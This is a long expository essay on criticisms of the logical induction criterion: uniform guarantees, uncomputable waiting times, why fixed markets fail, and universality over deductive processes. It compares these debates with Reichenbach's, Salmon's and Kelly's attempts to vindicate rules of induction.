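Eisenstat had argued that one versatile trader can enforce consistency on a growing set of sentences. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, he also considered the uniform guarantee a critic might want instead: for every ε > 0, there is a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε. He thought this was far too much to ask, because a trader's program can contain facts that are very hard to compute.

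Nobody could in practice compute the three digits of pi that start at position Ack(40,40). There are 1,000 possible blocks, from 000 to 999, so a sensible reasoner prices a share that pays one dollar if a given block is correct at about a tenth of a cent. If the block is in fact 417, one trader's whole program could be an instruction to buy 1,000 shares of "the block is 417" on day 40. The shares cost one dollar in total and will be worth 1,000 dollars when the deductive process computes the digits. The trader is efficient because it never computes anything. Nobody today could write this program knowing that it was the right one, but the definition covers every efficient program, including the one that happens to contain the right digits.

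If the market prices a true sentence below d dollars, a trader with that sentence written into its program can multiply its stake by more than 1/d. Whatever day the critic proposes, the market will offer some true sentence at a low price on a later day, and some trader's program will contain that sentence.

The example assumes that the digits of pi behave like random digits, which nobody has proved. Eisenstat said that he could construct a suitable truth using self-reference, but did not write it out. Provability induction is enough to construct one. The construction uses, for each day n, the sentence "the market's price for this sentence on day n is below d".

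1. Suppose that from some day on, the price is always d or more. Then all the later sentences are false, and the process can refute each one by running the market's algorithm and reading off the price.
2. A logical inductor learns to price an efficient list of refutable sentences near zero, for the same reason that it learns to price provable ones near a dollar. So the price falls below d after all, which contradicts step 1.
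3. The price is therefore below d on infinitely many days, and on each of those days the sentence is true.

A trader with one of those days written into its program can buy that day's sentence and multiply its stake by more than 1/d.

When d is 50 cents, the argument does not need the criterion. Every polynomial-time reasoner loses money on sentences of this kind, because a trader can calculate the price in advance and buy or sell accordingly. Here the trader does not need to calculate the price, because its program can contain the right order. So on every day there is a trader that at least doubles its money with a single order. This holds for any reasoner with computable prices, whatever standard it meets, provided that the process eventually settles claims about those prices.

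Extra computing power does not remove the problem. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, which answers a question of Eisenstat's, starts from one logical inductor and the sentences "this market's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". It then builds a second logical inductor against traders who have enough time to calculate the first one's prices. Because these traders can calculate the answers, the second market learns to price the sentences correctly. But someone can write the same kind of sentence about the second market's prices, and the second market will do no better with those than the first did with its own.

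So no computable reasoner can achieve a common day for all traders, and it is unfair to hold its absence against this criterion in particular. But the traders in this argument win by luck. If 1,000 of them each have a different block of digits in their program and a dollar to spend on it, one gains 999 dollars, the rest lose a dollar each, and the market breaks even. A fair lottery also has a winner, and that doesn't mean the tickets were mispriced. When a reasoner prices A and "not A" at a third each, a trader can profit by buying both, without a lucky fact and without other traders losing money. Eisenstat's argument shows that some trader will win on any given day, but not that a trader must be able to profit from prices like these.

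Under the criterion, each efficient trader with bounded losses has a day after which its best possible winnings rise by less than a cent. If we leave out traders with a lot of information written into them and consider only programs of up to 1,000 characters, there are finitely many such traders, so one of these days is the latest. Every logical inductor therefore has a uniform guarantee against all of these short traders after that day. Rob would gain very little from this guarantee unless someone could tell him when that day is.

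### Sorting the provable from the refutable

Mennen is the commenter who compared logical induction to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem with no polynomial-time solution. He made the comparison because nobody can calculate how long to run a logical inductor before its price for a sentence is close to the limit.

Goldbach's conjecture shows why we shouldn't expect a program to be able to name the day. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and checking that number refutes the conjecture, so a logical inductor's price for it must go to zero. Suppose a program could name a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could run the market past that day and look at the price. If it was above 25 cents, its limit could not be zero, so we would know that the conjecture was true.

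Mennen's argument covers every sentence at once. Given such a program, we could sort sentences into two piles as follows.

1. Ask the program for the day that belongs to the sentence, and run the market up to that day.
2. If the price is above 50 cents, put the sentence on the "yes" pile. Otherwise put it on the "no" pile.

The price of a provable sentence converges to a dollar, so on the named day it is at least 75 cents, and the sentence goes on the "yes" pile. The price of a refutable sentence converges to zero, so on the named day it is at most 25 cents, and the sentence goes on the "no" pile. Sentences that are neither can go on either pile. The procedure always finishes, and it never puts a provable sentence and a refutable one on the same pile.

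No computer program can do this, if arithmetic is consistent. Using Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence G that amounts to "the sorting program puts this sentence on the 'no' pile". If the program puts G on the "yes" pile, then G is false, and we can prove this by writing out the program's run step by step. G is therefore refutable and belonged on the "no" pile. If the program instead puts G on the "no" pile, then G is true, the same kind of written-out run proves it, and it belonged on the "yes" pile. Either way the program sorts G wrongly, so no such program exists, and nothing can calculate the waiting times it would need.

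This proof assumes only that a computer can calculate the prices, that provable sentences end up at a dollar and that refutable ones end up at zero. It therefore applies to Demski's 2012 method and to the crude reasoner that prices everything at zero until it finds a proof, as well as to logical inductors. Any computable reasoner that meets a standard demanding the right limits for all of arithmetic has uncomputable waiting times, so the proof cannot help us choose between such reasoners, including the crude one and the 2016 algorithm.

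The proof shows only that every proposed program fails for some sentence. Mennen's conclusion that, at least in the naive sense, there is no way even in principle to run a logical inductor for long enough to trust its probabilities is therefore too strong as a claim about individual questions. For example, we know roughly how many steps it takes to compute the millionth digit of pi. Once the process publishes the answer, anyone who buys the true sentence is ahead immediately, and for trades that pay off at once, the bound on winnings sets a date by which the 2016 algorithm must correct the price. The problem is with sentences such as "this program never stops", which no calculation of predictable length will settle.

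The distance from a price to its limit is also a poor measure of how well the reasoner is doing. On day 40 the true block of digits costs a tenth of a cent, which is what a good reasoner should charge, even though its limit is a dollar. Mennen was aware of this. He wrote that Garrabrant and colleagues give subtler reasons to take early prices seriously, but that all of them are promises that some pattern will eventually hold, in the same sense of "eventually". He is right about provability induction, for example. A list that repeats one theorem for ever is efficient, and the guarantee starts on the day given by the waiting time for that theorem, which no program can calculate in general.

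A date would also mean little unless we agreed on how much computing happens in a day. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if you take any logical inductor and read its prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, you get a market that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The n-th reading falls on day 2<sup>2ⁿ</sup>. An exponential-time trader needs at most about 2<sup>nᶜ</sup> steps to choose its n-th trades, for some fixed c. This is small compared with the day number, so an efficient trader in the original market has time to copy those trades. The numbering of days is therefore partly conventional. Renumbering them would not meet the critics' demand, because if we could calculate a waiting time under one numbering, we could convert it to the other.

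### Odds on one isolated claim

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue that no theory can tell a reasoner what odds to give on one isolated claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They argue that a theory can at most require the reasoner to learn over a sequence of problems, and they base their own standard, the boundedly rational inductive agent, on that requirement.

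The argument is persuasive for an isolated claim. Someone with unlimited computing power would give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1 or 0, if that power could settle it. A limited reasoner wants a number in between, and the conjecture alone doesn't determine one. Most mathematicians would think 1% far too low, but this is because of the many even numbers that people have checked, or the past record of conjectures that survived similar checking. Both are collections of other claims. Even the obvious probability of one half for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" depends on treating the digit as one of many. If we knew only that a sentence was true or false, and nothing about similar sentences, we would have no reason to prefer one half to a third.

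The criterion places no restriction on the price of Goldbach's conjecture on any particular day, because a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. The winnings bound does prevent the 2016 algorithm from letting the price of an undecided claim fall below a certain floor once a suitable trader has joined the pool, but the floor's height depends on where the designer put that trader in the list.

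The argument still allows a standard to require something of a reasoner on a single day. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number between 4 and a trillion is the sum of two primes, so a reasoner who notices the implication should not give the conjecture a higher price than this weaker claim. A bookmaker can compare the two prices the same day and, if the conjecture has the higher price, make a sure profit without waiting for a proof of either claim. Dragonevskiy's test of language models works like this. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer rule out a theory that sets the level of the prices, which leaves plenty of room for one that restricts how prices relate to each other.

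The need to judge a reasoner on a sequence of problems is a reason to test it on many claims, but it also doesn't support a standard that applies only in the limit, where any finite number of claims is too few to matter. If a weather forecaster called each of a thousand independent events 80% likely and only 600 happened, the forecasts were almost certainly bad, and we can say so without knowing what would have happened over infinitely many days.

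### Good and bad company

Kosoy defended the criterion by comparing it to complexity theory, statistical learning theory and the merging of opinions, which are also asymptotic. Mennen answered that such theories usually come with good behaviour at finite sizes.

Statistical learning theory is a good place to test the comparison, because it has the same infinite list of candidates as logical induction. Suppose there is an endless list of rules for classifying examples, and one of them is always right. A learner sees random examples one at a time, all drawn independently from the same source, and always uses the first rule on the list that fits every example so far. If a rule is wrong more than 1% of the time, the probability that it fits m examples is less than 0.99<sup>m</sup>. Let the correct rule be at place k. The learner can only be using a bad rule if one of the k − 1 rules before it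 has survived, so the probability of this is less than

$$k\times 0.99^{m}.$$

If the correct rule is at place one million, 1,833 examples are enough to bring this below 1%. At place one trillion, 3,208 are enough, and at place 10<sup>100</sup>, 23,369 are enough.

No single number of examples is enough for every place on the list. The guarantee is pointwise, as Kosoy said it had to be, and nobody thinks the method worthless because of that. But anyone who knows the place of the correct rule can calculate how many examples the learner needs. Kosoy's comparison is therefore a good answer to the complaint that the criterion has no common day, but a poor answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate the separate days. Complexity theory has the same limitation as a comparison, because the definition of polynomial time ignores constants but the person who analyses an algorithm can usually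 calculate them. Merging of opinions is the closest match to the criterion, since Blackwell and Dubins give no rate of convergence.

The learner's numbers depend on the assumption that all the examples come independently from one source. The criterion makes no such assumption. The sentences can come in any order, and the answer to today's question may arrive tomorrow or in 10<sup>100</sup> days. Kosoy could fairly say that the criterion gives no dates because it is so general. Online learning, which makes equally weak assumptions about the order of the data, gives no dates either.

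Mennen proposed a second comparison from complexity theory, which he thought might be better than his first. Some programs use coin tosses to answer yes-or-no questions and are right more often than not. If such a program is right two times out of three, we can run it a few hundred times and trust the majority answer. If it is right with a probability of only 1/2 + 2<sup>−50</sup>, each run may still be quick, but we need around 10<sup>30</sup> runs before we can trust the majority. Mennen expected efficient approximations to logical induction to be like the second program. Each step would take a reasonable time, but they would never complete enough steps to reach accurate probabilities. This is a guess about the typical case, and the sorting argument does not prove it. A waiting time can be uncomputable because a few strange sentences take extremely long to settle, even if every sentence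 anyone cares about settles quickly. No theorem establishes which is true of logical inductors, though Mennen is right that the burden of proof is on those who expect the sentences we care about to settle quickly.

In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, Rob took the impossibility of a common day as a sign that the framework has the wrong "resolution". But the lack of a common day would count equally against Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation, which Rob held up as a model. That method has no common day either, because a rule far enough down its list always needs more examples than the learner has seen.

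His point is stronger when applied to the missing calculation. Requiring the right limit for every provable and refutable sentence of arithmetic was a choice, and that requirement makes the waiting times uncomputable. A theory that covered only questions with a known deadline would avoid Mennen's proof, but it would exclude open conjectures such as Goldbach's and so lose much of what made logical induction interesting.

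Kosoy had already moved in this direction, telling Mennen that she cared less about applications to formal logic than about forecasting, where the reasoner predicts a series of observations and sees each one soon afterwards. There is nothing to sort in that setting, because every question gets an answer on schedule. Rob called this a non sequitur and thought the problem was, if anything, more serious for forecasting. He did not say why, but a forecaster has to use the current probability right away, while a mathematician can often wait for the proof.

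A standard for forecasting cannot give dates either, because a pattern in the observations can start arbitrarily late. The Busy Beaver argument still applies, so the length of a trader's program gives no computable limit on how long it can wait before betting. This delay is less alarming than an uncomputable wait for a theorem, though, because the forecaster loses nothing by ignoring a trader that has not started betting.

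## Whether the criterion excludes the wrong reasoners

Rob's complaint was that the criterion lets poor reasoners through. Another objection is that it also turns away a reasoner that looks ideal.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price a logical inductor gives each sentence converges, and that the final prices are perfectly consistent. A reasoner that announced those final prices on day 1 and never changed them would fail the criterion, though most people would prefer it to a logical inductor. Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, proved in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018) that every market that quotes the same prices each day for ever fails the criterion.

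Most fixed markets fail because they misprice some theorem forever. To avoid this, a fixed market must price every theorem at a dollar and every refutable sentence at zero from the start, and Mennen uses a sorting argument to show that no program can do that for arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues require a market's prices to be computable, so the final prices do not count as a market under their framework. But their definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices, and according to Appel, a simple trader would exploit the final prices if an oracle announced them.

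### A dollar that moves through a tree

Suppose the deductive process never publishes anything about a particular infinite string of zeros and ones. The first level of the tree has two sentences, "the string starts with 0" and "the string starts with 1". The second level has four, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and level m has 2<sup>m</sup>. In every possible world, exactly one sentence on each level is true.

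The trader works through the tree level by level. Each day it sells whatever it bought the day before and spends one dollar on the next sentence. Because the prices never change, each sale returns exactly the dollar it paid. With some invented prices, the first two levels and the end of the third look like this:

| Day | Sentence: the string starts with | Price | Shares for a dollar | Net worth if true |
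|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60¢ | 1.67 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 40¢ | 2.50 | +1.50 |
| 3 | 00 | 35¢ | 2.86 | +1.86 |
| 4 | 01 | 25¢ | 4.00 | +3.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 28¢ | 3.57 | +2.57 |
| 6 | 11 | 12¢ | 8.33 | +7.33 |
| 13 | 110 | 7¢ | 14.29 | +13.29 |
| 14 | 111 | 5¢ | 20.00 | +19.00 |

If the sentence it holds is false, the trader's net worth is −$1, and it can never fall lower. In a world where the string starts with 111, the trader's net worth is $1.50 on day 2, $7.33 on day 6, $19 on day 14, and −$1 on all other days before day 14.

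The general proof goes as follows.

1. The prices on each level must add up to a dollar. Otherwise a trader could buy or sell the whole level every day at a riskless profit.
2. Level m has 2<sup>m</sup> sentences, so at least one of them costs no more than 2<sup>−m</sup> dollars.
3. On the day the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 2<sup>m</sup> shares. The process never rules the sentence out, so in some possible world they are worth at least 2<sup>m</sup> dollars. That is 1,024 dollars at level 10 and over a million at level 20.
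4. The trader's net worth has a floor of −1 and no ceiling, so it exploits the market.

The trader is efficient because it only has to write down the n-th sentence on day n, which takes about log₂ n bits. An order for a dollar's worth of shares grows without bound as the price approaches zero, so the trader should also cap its order at 2ⁿ shares on day n. This keeps its orders continuous and doesn't affect step 3.

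The large gains can all come from the same world. If we start at the top of the tree and always take the cheaper continuation, the price at least halves at every step. This path gives an infinite string, and so a possible world, in which the trader's peaks grow without limit.

This trader cannot exploit a logical inductor, because the inductor's prices move. Suppose a sentence costs 10 cents on the day the trader buys it and 9 cents the day after. The trader then loses 10 cents on the round trip, and ten such trips use up its dollar. If it stops there, its gains are bounded, and if it keeps trading on borrowed money, its losses are unbounded. In the 2016 algorithm, the trader's own orders help push the price up on the day it buys. The price of each sentence can still settle eventually, because the trader buys and sells each sentence only once.

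### A flaw in the example

A string that the process never mentions may seem artificial, so Appel also gave an example from arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, any consistent theory of arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided. In the example, the first bit records whether Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, the second records whether PA plus the claim that PA is consistent is itself consistent, and so on.

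Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that some of these strings cannot occur. If the stronger theory is consistent, the weaker one must be too, so a 1 can never follow a 0. This leaves only strings with a run of ones followed by zeros forever, such as 11100000.

The trader still exploits the market despite the slip. Let p be the price of a string when its first zero appears. The price stays at p after that, because the remaining zeros follow automatically, so the trader's net worth in that world never exceeds 1/p − 1. These worlds exclude one another, so their prices add up to at most a dollar. Since there are infinitely many of them, the prices must include arbitrarily small ones, and the ceilings 1/p − 1 have no common limit. This is enough for exploitation, because the definition pools the trader's net worth over all possible worlds. The slip does invalidate the stronger claim that the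 trader has unlimited peaks in a single world.

To recover that claim, Eisenstat suggested using sentences that refer to their own provability, like the one in Gödel's proof. At each branching point, we can construct a sentence that the axioms and all earlier choices together can neither prove nor refute, so neither continuation is ever ruled out. He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had used a similar construction in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which describes a reasoner whose probabilities are consistent and largely accurate about themselves.

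### What should count as a win

Appel's trader never collects any of this money. It sells its shares for a dollar every time, and the process never settles any sentence in the tree, so after ten million days it is still trading with the same dollar.

Appel distinguishes two demands within the criterion. The first is that nobody should be able to profit in every possible world, as a trader does by buying A and "not A" at a third of a dollar each. The final prices meet this demand. The second is that the reasoner should not price anything so low that a trader can become unboundedly rich in *some* possible world by buying it. The final prices fail this demand, as any fixed prices must, because a reasoner that divides one dollar among a million exclusive possibilities has to price at least one of them at a millionth of a dollar or less.

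We can't drop the second demand, because it is the source of non-dogmatism. The trader in that proof also gains only in some possible worlds. Appel therefore looked for a narrower definition of exploitation and suggested two.

The first option is to count unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive total probability. The world reached by the cheaper continuations has probability zero. Appel adds that nobody could name it in advance, because if a program could print the string, a logical inductor's final prices for its beginnings would all stay above some positive number. It seems unfair to fault a reasoner for neglecting such a world.

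This does not deal with Appel's own trader, because that trader visits every sentence in the tree. Suppose each string of m bits costs 2<sup>−m</sup> dollars. Then the trader's net worth peaks at 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 dollars at level m in *every* possible world. Each world on its own has probability zero, but together they have probability one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final prices of a logical inductor give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives it, which is itself at least a fixed fraction of 2<sup>−m</sup>. These prices therefore also give positive total probability to the worlds in which the trader has unlimited peaks.

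Appel's second suggestion is to require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity, so that occasional peaks are not enough. His own trader fails this requirement because its net worth is −1 on most days in any given world. But Eisenstat sketched another trader that meets it against every fixed market.

His trader buys a series of ever more specific sentences and keeps them. It spends half a dollar on the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, and it chooses them so that the n-th costs at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. Each purchase therefore buys at least one share. At the prices in the table it could choose 1, 11 and 111:

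- 50 cents on "starts with 1" at 40 cents buys 1.25 shares.
- 25 cents on "starts with 11" at 12 cents buys 2.08 shares.
- 12.5 cents on "starts with 111" at 5 cents buys 2.5 shares.

If the string starts with 111, the trader has paid 87.5 cents for shares worth 5.83 dollars. Its total spending never reaches a dollar. In the world where all its sentences are true, each purchase raises its net worth by at least a dollar, less the small cost of the purchase. Its net worth never falls in that world, so it tends to infinity.

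The difficulty is choosing the sentences. A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so the trader cannot compare two almost equal prices exactly and may choose a sentence that later turns out to be too expensive. Eisenstat's solution is to test the prices more and more sharply over time. If a sentence fails a later test, the trader sells it along with all the more specific ones and picks a replacement. The trader recovers exactly what it paid, because the prices are fixed. Eisenstat expected the remaining details to be routine but did not write them out.

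### Putting the two suggestions together

Appel offered these as separate ideas and said there were probably others. Neither idea alone saves the final prices, but a short calculation shows that the two together do.

Fixed, consistent prices define a probability distribution over worlds under which every trade is fair, so the trader's average net worth, weighted by the probability of each world, is exactly zero every day. If its net worth never fell below −1 dollar and tended to infinity in a set of worlds with a total probability of 1%, then on some day it would be above 1,000 dollars in worlds with a total probability of at least half a percent. Those worlds would contribute at least 5 dollars to the average, and all the others together could subtract at most 1 dollar, so the average would be above zero, which is impossible. The argument requires that the trader's net worth tend to infinity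 and that it do so in worlds with positive total probability. If its net worth only has to peak, it can peak on different days in different worlds while the average stays at zero, as it does for Appel's trader. If the gains can be confined to a set of worlds with total probability zero, they don't affect the average, as with Eisenstat's trader.

The combined definition has a serious problem if the reasoner's own prices supply the probabilities. Suppose a fixed market gives some undecidable sentence a price of zero. A trader can take a free share every day and make unlimited profit in the worlds where the sentence is true. But the reasoner has given those worlds probability zero, so none of the gains count. A reasoner could excuse any dogma this way by being certain of it. Preserving non-dogmatism would require probabilities that come from somewhere else and give some weight to every consistent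 theory that a program can list. Appel asked only for "some appropriate measure on worlds" and left open the hardest choice, which is what measure to use.

### Working for every deductive process

The theorem worried some readers, one of whom wrote in 2026 of having abandoned logical induction because of it. When the same worry came up in June 2021, a researcher who had worked on the question with Eisenstat replied that the result was puzzling but did the criterion little harm. According to this reply, fixed markets can meet a weaker criterion, under which a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money. The weaker criterion accepts the same *methods* as the original if those methods must work for every deductive process.

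Garrabrant and colleagues state the criterion for a single market and a single process. A method is more general, since it takes whatever the process has published so far and returns today's prices. The 2016 algorithm is such a method, and it works for every process. The reply argued that this universality makes the theory interesting, and that the original paper should have included it in the criterion.

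Universality rules out fixed markets under either criterion. Suppose the market always prices "the string starts with 0" at 60 cents. If a process publishes that sentence on day 5, a trader who buys a share a day from then on gains 40 cents per share in every remaining world. If the process instead publishes that the string starts with 1, a trader who sells a share a day gains 60 cents per share. A market with any other fixed price is also exploitable under at least one of these processes.

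The criterion also separates learning from foreknowledge. If a process publishes one binary digit of the square root of 2 each day without saying where the digits come from, a reasoner with a built-in program for the square root of 2 can price every digit correctly from day 1. It meets the criterion for that process although it has learned nothing. If the process published the digits of the square root of 3 instead, this reasoner would keep predicting the wrong number forever, and a trader who bought the published digits would exploit it. The 2016 algorithm has to handle both processes, and it can because in either case some efficient trader computes the right digits and the prices come to reflect that trader's bets.

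But a method can have answers built in and still be universal, as long as it abandons them when they prove wrong. It could start by predicting the digits of the square root of 2 and switch to the 2016 algorithm the first time a published digit disagrees. If the published digits are those of the square root of 2, it is always right. Otherwise, it differs from the 2016 algorithm on only finitely many days.

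This kind of method seems to give a counterexample to the equivalence as the 2021 reply recalled it, which covered uncomputable methods as well as computable ones. Suppose a method stores the final prices for Peano arithmetic. It quotes them as long as the published list matches the standard process, and at the first mismatch it switches to the 2016 algorithm, which can start from any finite history of prices. On the standard process its prices never change, so it meets the weaker criterion but, by Appel's theorem, fails the original. On every other process it meets both. It therefore seems to meet the weaker criterion on every process but not the original, which would contradict the equivalence.

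The reply was from memory and warned that the theorem might need further technical assumptions. A later account of the same work says that the two criteria agree whenever the reasoner is computable, but calls this only roughly right. Computability would exclude the method with the stored prices, since no program can contain them. The proof was still unpublished when a reader later asked about it, and no written version seems to have appeared since. For now, the equivalence is a plausible claim by people who know the subject well, and its exact conditions are unknown.

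### The path and the endpoint

The criterion tests whether prices keep responding to traders forever, rather than where a reasoner's beliefs end up. A logical inductor and the fixed market that quotes its final prices end up with the same beliefs, but only the logical inductor meets the criterion. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a reasoner meets it. Appel described the criterion as a restriction on the "dance" of the traders on the way to the limit.

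For a theory of limited reasoners, this is partly reassuring. The final prices for arithmetic cannot be computed, so excluding them excludes no reasoner that anyone could build. The objection is more serious for the idea that the criterion explains what good beliefs are, since the criterion rejects beliefs whose only defect is that they have nothing left to learn from the process. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls noticing in February 2016 that several of his goals followed from the requirement that no gambler with finite starting wealth should be able to reach infinite returns. Appel's trader, with its single dollar, never reaches infinite returns, so it does not show that the final prices violate this original requirement. A commenter on that history asked Garrabrant whether the criterion should change because of Appel's theorem.

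The criterion's strictness does exclude one reasoner that is easy to build. This reasoner believes that an unseen coin is fair and that its tosses are independent, so it prices every string of m results at 2<sup>−m</sup> dollars. A short program can compute these prices, and they never need to change if nobody reveals a toss. They still fail the criterion, because Eisenstat's trader can buy one share each of "the first toss is heads", "the first two are heads" and so on for less than a dollar in total, and the value of its shares grows without limit if every toss is heads.

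Whether that is a fault depends on what we want from the reasoner. In ordinary statistics, a fair coin is a good model. Solomonoff's predictor gives a little probability to "always heads" and to every other pattern that a program can print, and the criterion requires something similar. This is useful if the tosses may one day be revealed, because a reasoner that gave "always heads" zero probability could see a million heads in a row and still give the next toss even odds. If the tosses will never be revealed, it protects the reasoner only from a trader who could never collect any winnings.

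## The same dispute about rules of induction

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1930s about whether success in the limit can justify a method of induction, which draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The argument began with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. His critics made much the same complaint that Rob later made about logical induction, and Reichenbach's successors tried to answer it by adding further demands.

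### If any method works

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction. Logic does not guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and pointing to induction's good record is circular, because only someone who already trusts induction would expect the record to continue. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepted both points but rejected Hume's assumption that to justify a method we must show that its conclusions are true. His counterexample is a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but has reason enough to operate because he knows that nothing else can.

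Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find the limit of a frequency. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever and keeps track of the proportion of heads. The proportion has a limit p if, for any margin you choose, it eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. Reichenbach's rule, which philosophers call the straight rule, estimates the limit as the frequency observed so far, which is m/n after m heads in n tosses.

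The straight rule provably finds the limit if there is one, because its estimate is the proportion so far and approaches whatever limit the proportion approaches. Some sequences have no limit. If the tosses came in runs of 1 head, 10 tails, 100 heads, 1,000 tails and so on, the proportion of heads would swing between about 9% and 91% forever, and no method could find a limit. The straight rule therefore finds the limit whenever any method can. Reichenbach called its estimate "the best wager we can lay".

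### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

The doctor's reasoning requires that nothing except an operation will work, but the straight rule is not the only rule that finds the limit. Another is to take the observed frequency and add 1000/n. With a coin that keeps landing heads 60% of the time, the two rules give these estimates:

| Tosses | Heads | Straight rule | Frequency plus 1000/n |
|---|---|---|---|
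| 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 0.6 | 0.601 |

An estimate of 10.6 is absurd, since no frequency can be above 1. But 1000/n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the second rule converges to the same limit as the first, as does any rule that adds to the first a correction that tends to zero.

Reichenbach later considered only rivals whose estimates stay between 0 and 1, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*. This restriction doesn't help much. If we cap the second rule's estimates at 1, then after 100 tosses, 40 of them tails, it will predict that practically every toss in the long run will be heads, and it will keep predicting this until about toss 2,500. More generally, for any number x between 0 and 1, the rule that adds 100(x − 0.6)/n to the frequency, cut off at 0 and 1 where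 necessary, converges and gives exactly x after 60 heads in 100 tosses. So requiring convergence does not exclude any estimate on this evidence.

Reichenbach knew that such rivals existed. He preferred the straight rule because it was simpler and carried the "smallest risk", and he thought the choice hardly mattered because all these rules converge to the same value. But they agree only in the limit, and *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction* (Schurz 2021) adds that a rival may converge faster. For example, after one toss of a fair coin, the straight rule gives 1 or 0 as the estimated frequency of heads. The rule (m + 1)/(n + 2), which has the same limit, gives 2/3 or 1/3, much closer to the true value of 1/2.

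A second objection, which Schurz credits to John Lenz and Nicholas Rescher, concerns the straight rule itself. A coin could land heads a million times and tails ever after. The limiting frequency of heads would then be 0, but after a million tosses the straight rule would estimate it as 1. The estimate can be off by this maximum amount after any finite number of tosses.

Reichenbach tried to answer this by replacing the limit with a "practical limit", a value that the frequency is close to after some chosen finite time, even if the frequency moves away later. Schurz points out that this change breaks the original argument. Once the time matters, a method that gets close to the value sooner than the straight rule is better, and Reichenbach had not proved that no such method exists.

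### Salmon's two conditions

Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon tried to exclude the rival rules in *On vindicating induction* (1963). He required a rule's estimates to behave like frequencies, so that the estimates for a complete set of exclusive outcomes add up to 1. He also required "linguistic invariance", meaning that an estimate should not change when we describe the same evidence in different words.

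The rule that adds 1000/n fails the first condition, because after 60 heads in 100 tosses it gives heads 10.6 and tails 10.4. The rule (m + 1)/(n + 2) passes, since its estimates for heads and tails add up to 1. With three outcomes, though, we have to divide by n + 3 to keep the total at 1. Suppose 60 of 100 balls drawn from an urn are red. If we sort the balls into red and not red, the estimate for red is 61/102, and if we sort them into red, blue and green, it is 61/103. The evidence about red is the same in both cases, so the rule is inconsistent.

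Together, the conditions are very strong. Let e(k) be the estimate a rule gives to an outcome seen k times in n observations, and suppose the draws were red a times, blue b times and green c times.

1. The estimates add up to 1, so e(a) + e(b) + e(c) = 1.
2. Someone who sorts the balls only into red and not red has seen "not red" b + c times, so e(a) + e(b + c) = 1.
3. Therefore e(b + c) = e(b) + e(c). This makes the estimate proportional to the count, and an outcome that never occurs gets zero.
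4. If every ball is red, the estimate for red must be 1. So e(k) = k/n, which is the straight rule.

If this argument succeeds, the short run is no longer free, and 60 heads in 100 tosses permits only the estimate 0.6.

It has two weaknesses. The first comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that we observe before some future time t and find green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. The straight rule therefore predicts that in the long run nearly all emeralds will be green and nearly all will be grue, which means blue for any not observed before t. Under linguistic invariance we can't treat the two words differently, so the straight rule is ruled out along with its rivals. Salmon responded by restricting the predicates that the rule may use. But then someone has to decide which predicates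 are acceptable, and convergence doesn't determine that.

The other weakness is the assumption that only the counts matter. A rule could give 100% to whatever the first toss showed, stick to this for 10<sup>100</sup> tosses, and then switch to the straight rule. Its estimates would always add up to 1, wouldn't depend on how we describe the outcomes, and would converge. To exclude it, we would also have to require that a rule ignore the order of the observations, which is sensible for a coin but not for a machine that is wearing out.

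The encyclopedia's article on Reichenbach concludes that Salmon "tried in vain" to save the straight rule. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon conceded that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) reports that Salmon decided Reichenbach's means-ends argument could not constrain the short run without independent norms of rationality, such as Bayesian ones.

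### Kelly's fewest reversals

Kevin Kelly, one of the main developers of formal learning theory, wanted to keep Reichenbach's approach and add another aim. The theory studies which methods are certain to settle on the right answer to a question, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Among those methods, Kelly prefers the ones that change their answer as few times as possible before settling on it.

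The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives an example with emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they switch from green to blue, and that the switch could come at any time. The natural method is to answer "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then to name the time of the switch. This method changes its answer at most once. Another method is to predict, after one green emerald, a switch at the third. If the third is green too, this method must eventually change its answer to "all green", or it would never be right if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald can then appear and force a second change. The same reasoning applies to any method that predicts a switch after only green emeralds have been seen.

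This is short-run advice, and it does not require us to decide that "grue" is an improper word. But it still allows someone to withhold judgement for the first 10<sup>100</sup> green emeralds and then say "all green", since they would change their answer at most once. Schulte therefore adds a test of speed, which a method fails if some other method would reach the right answer at least as soon whatever the emeralds are like, and sooner in some cases. Only the natural method passes both tests.

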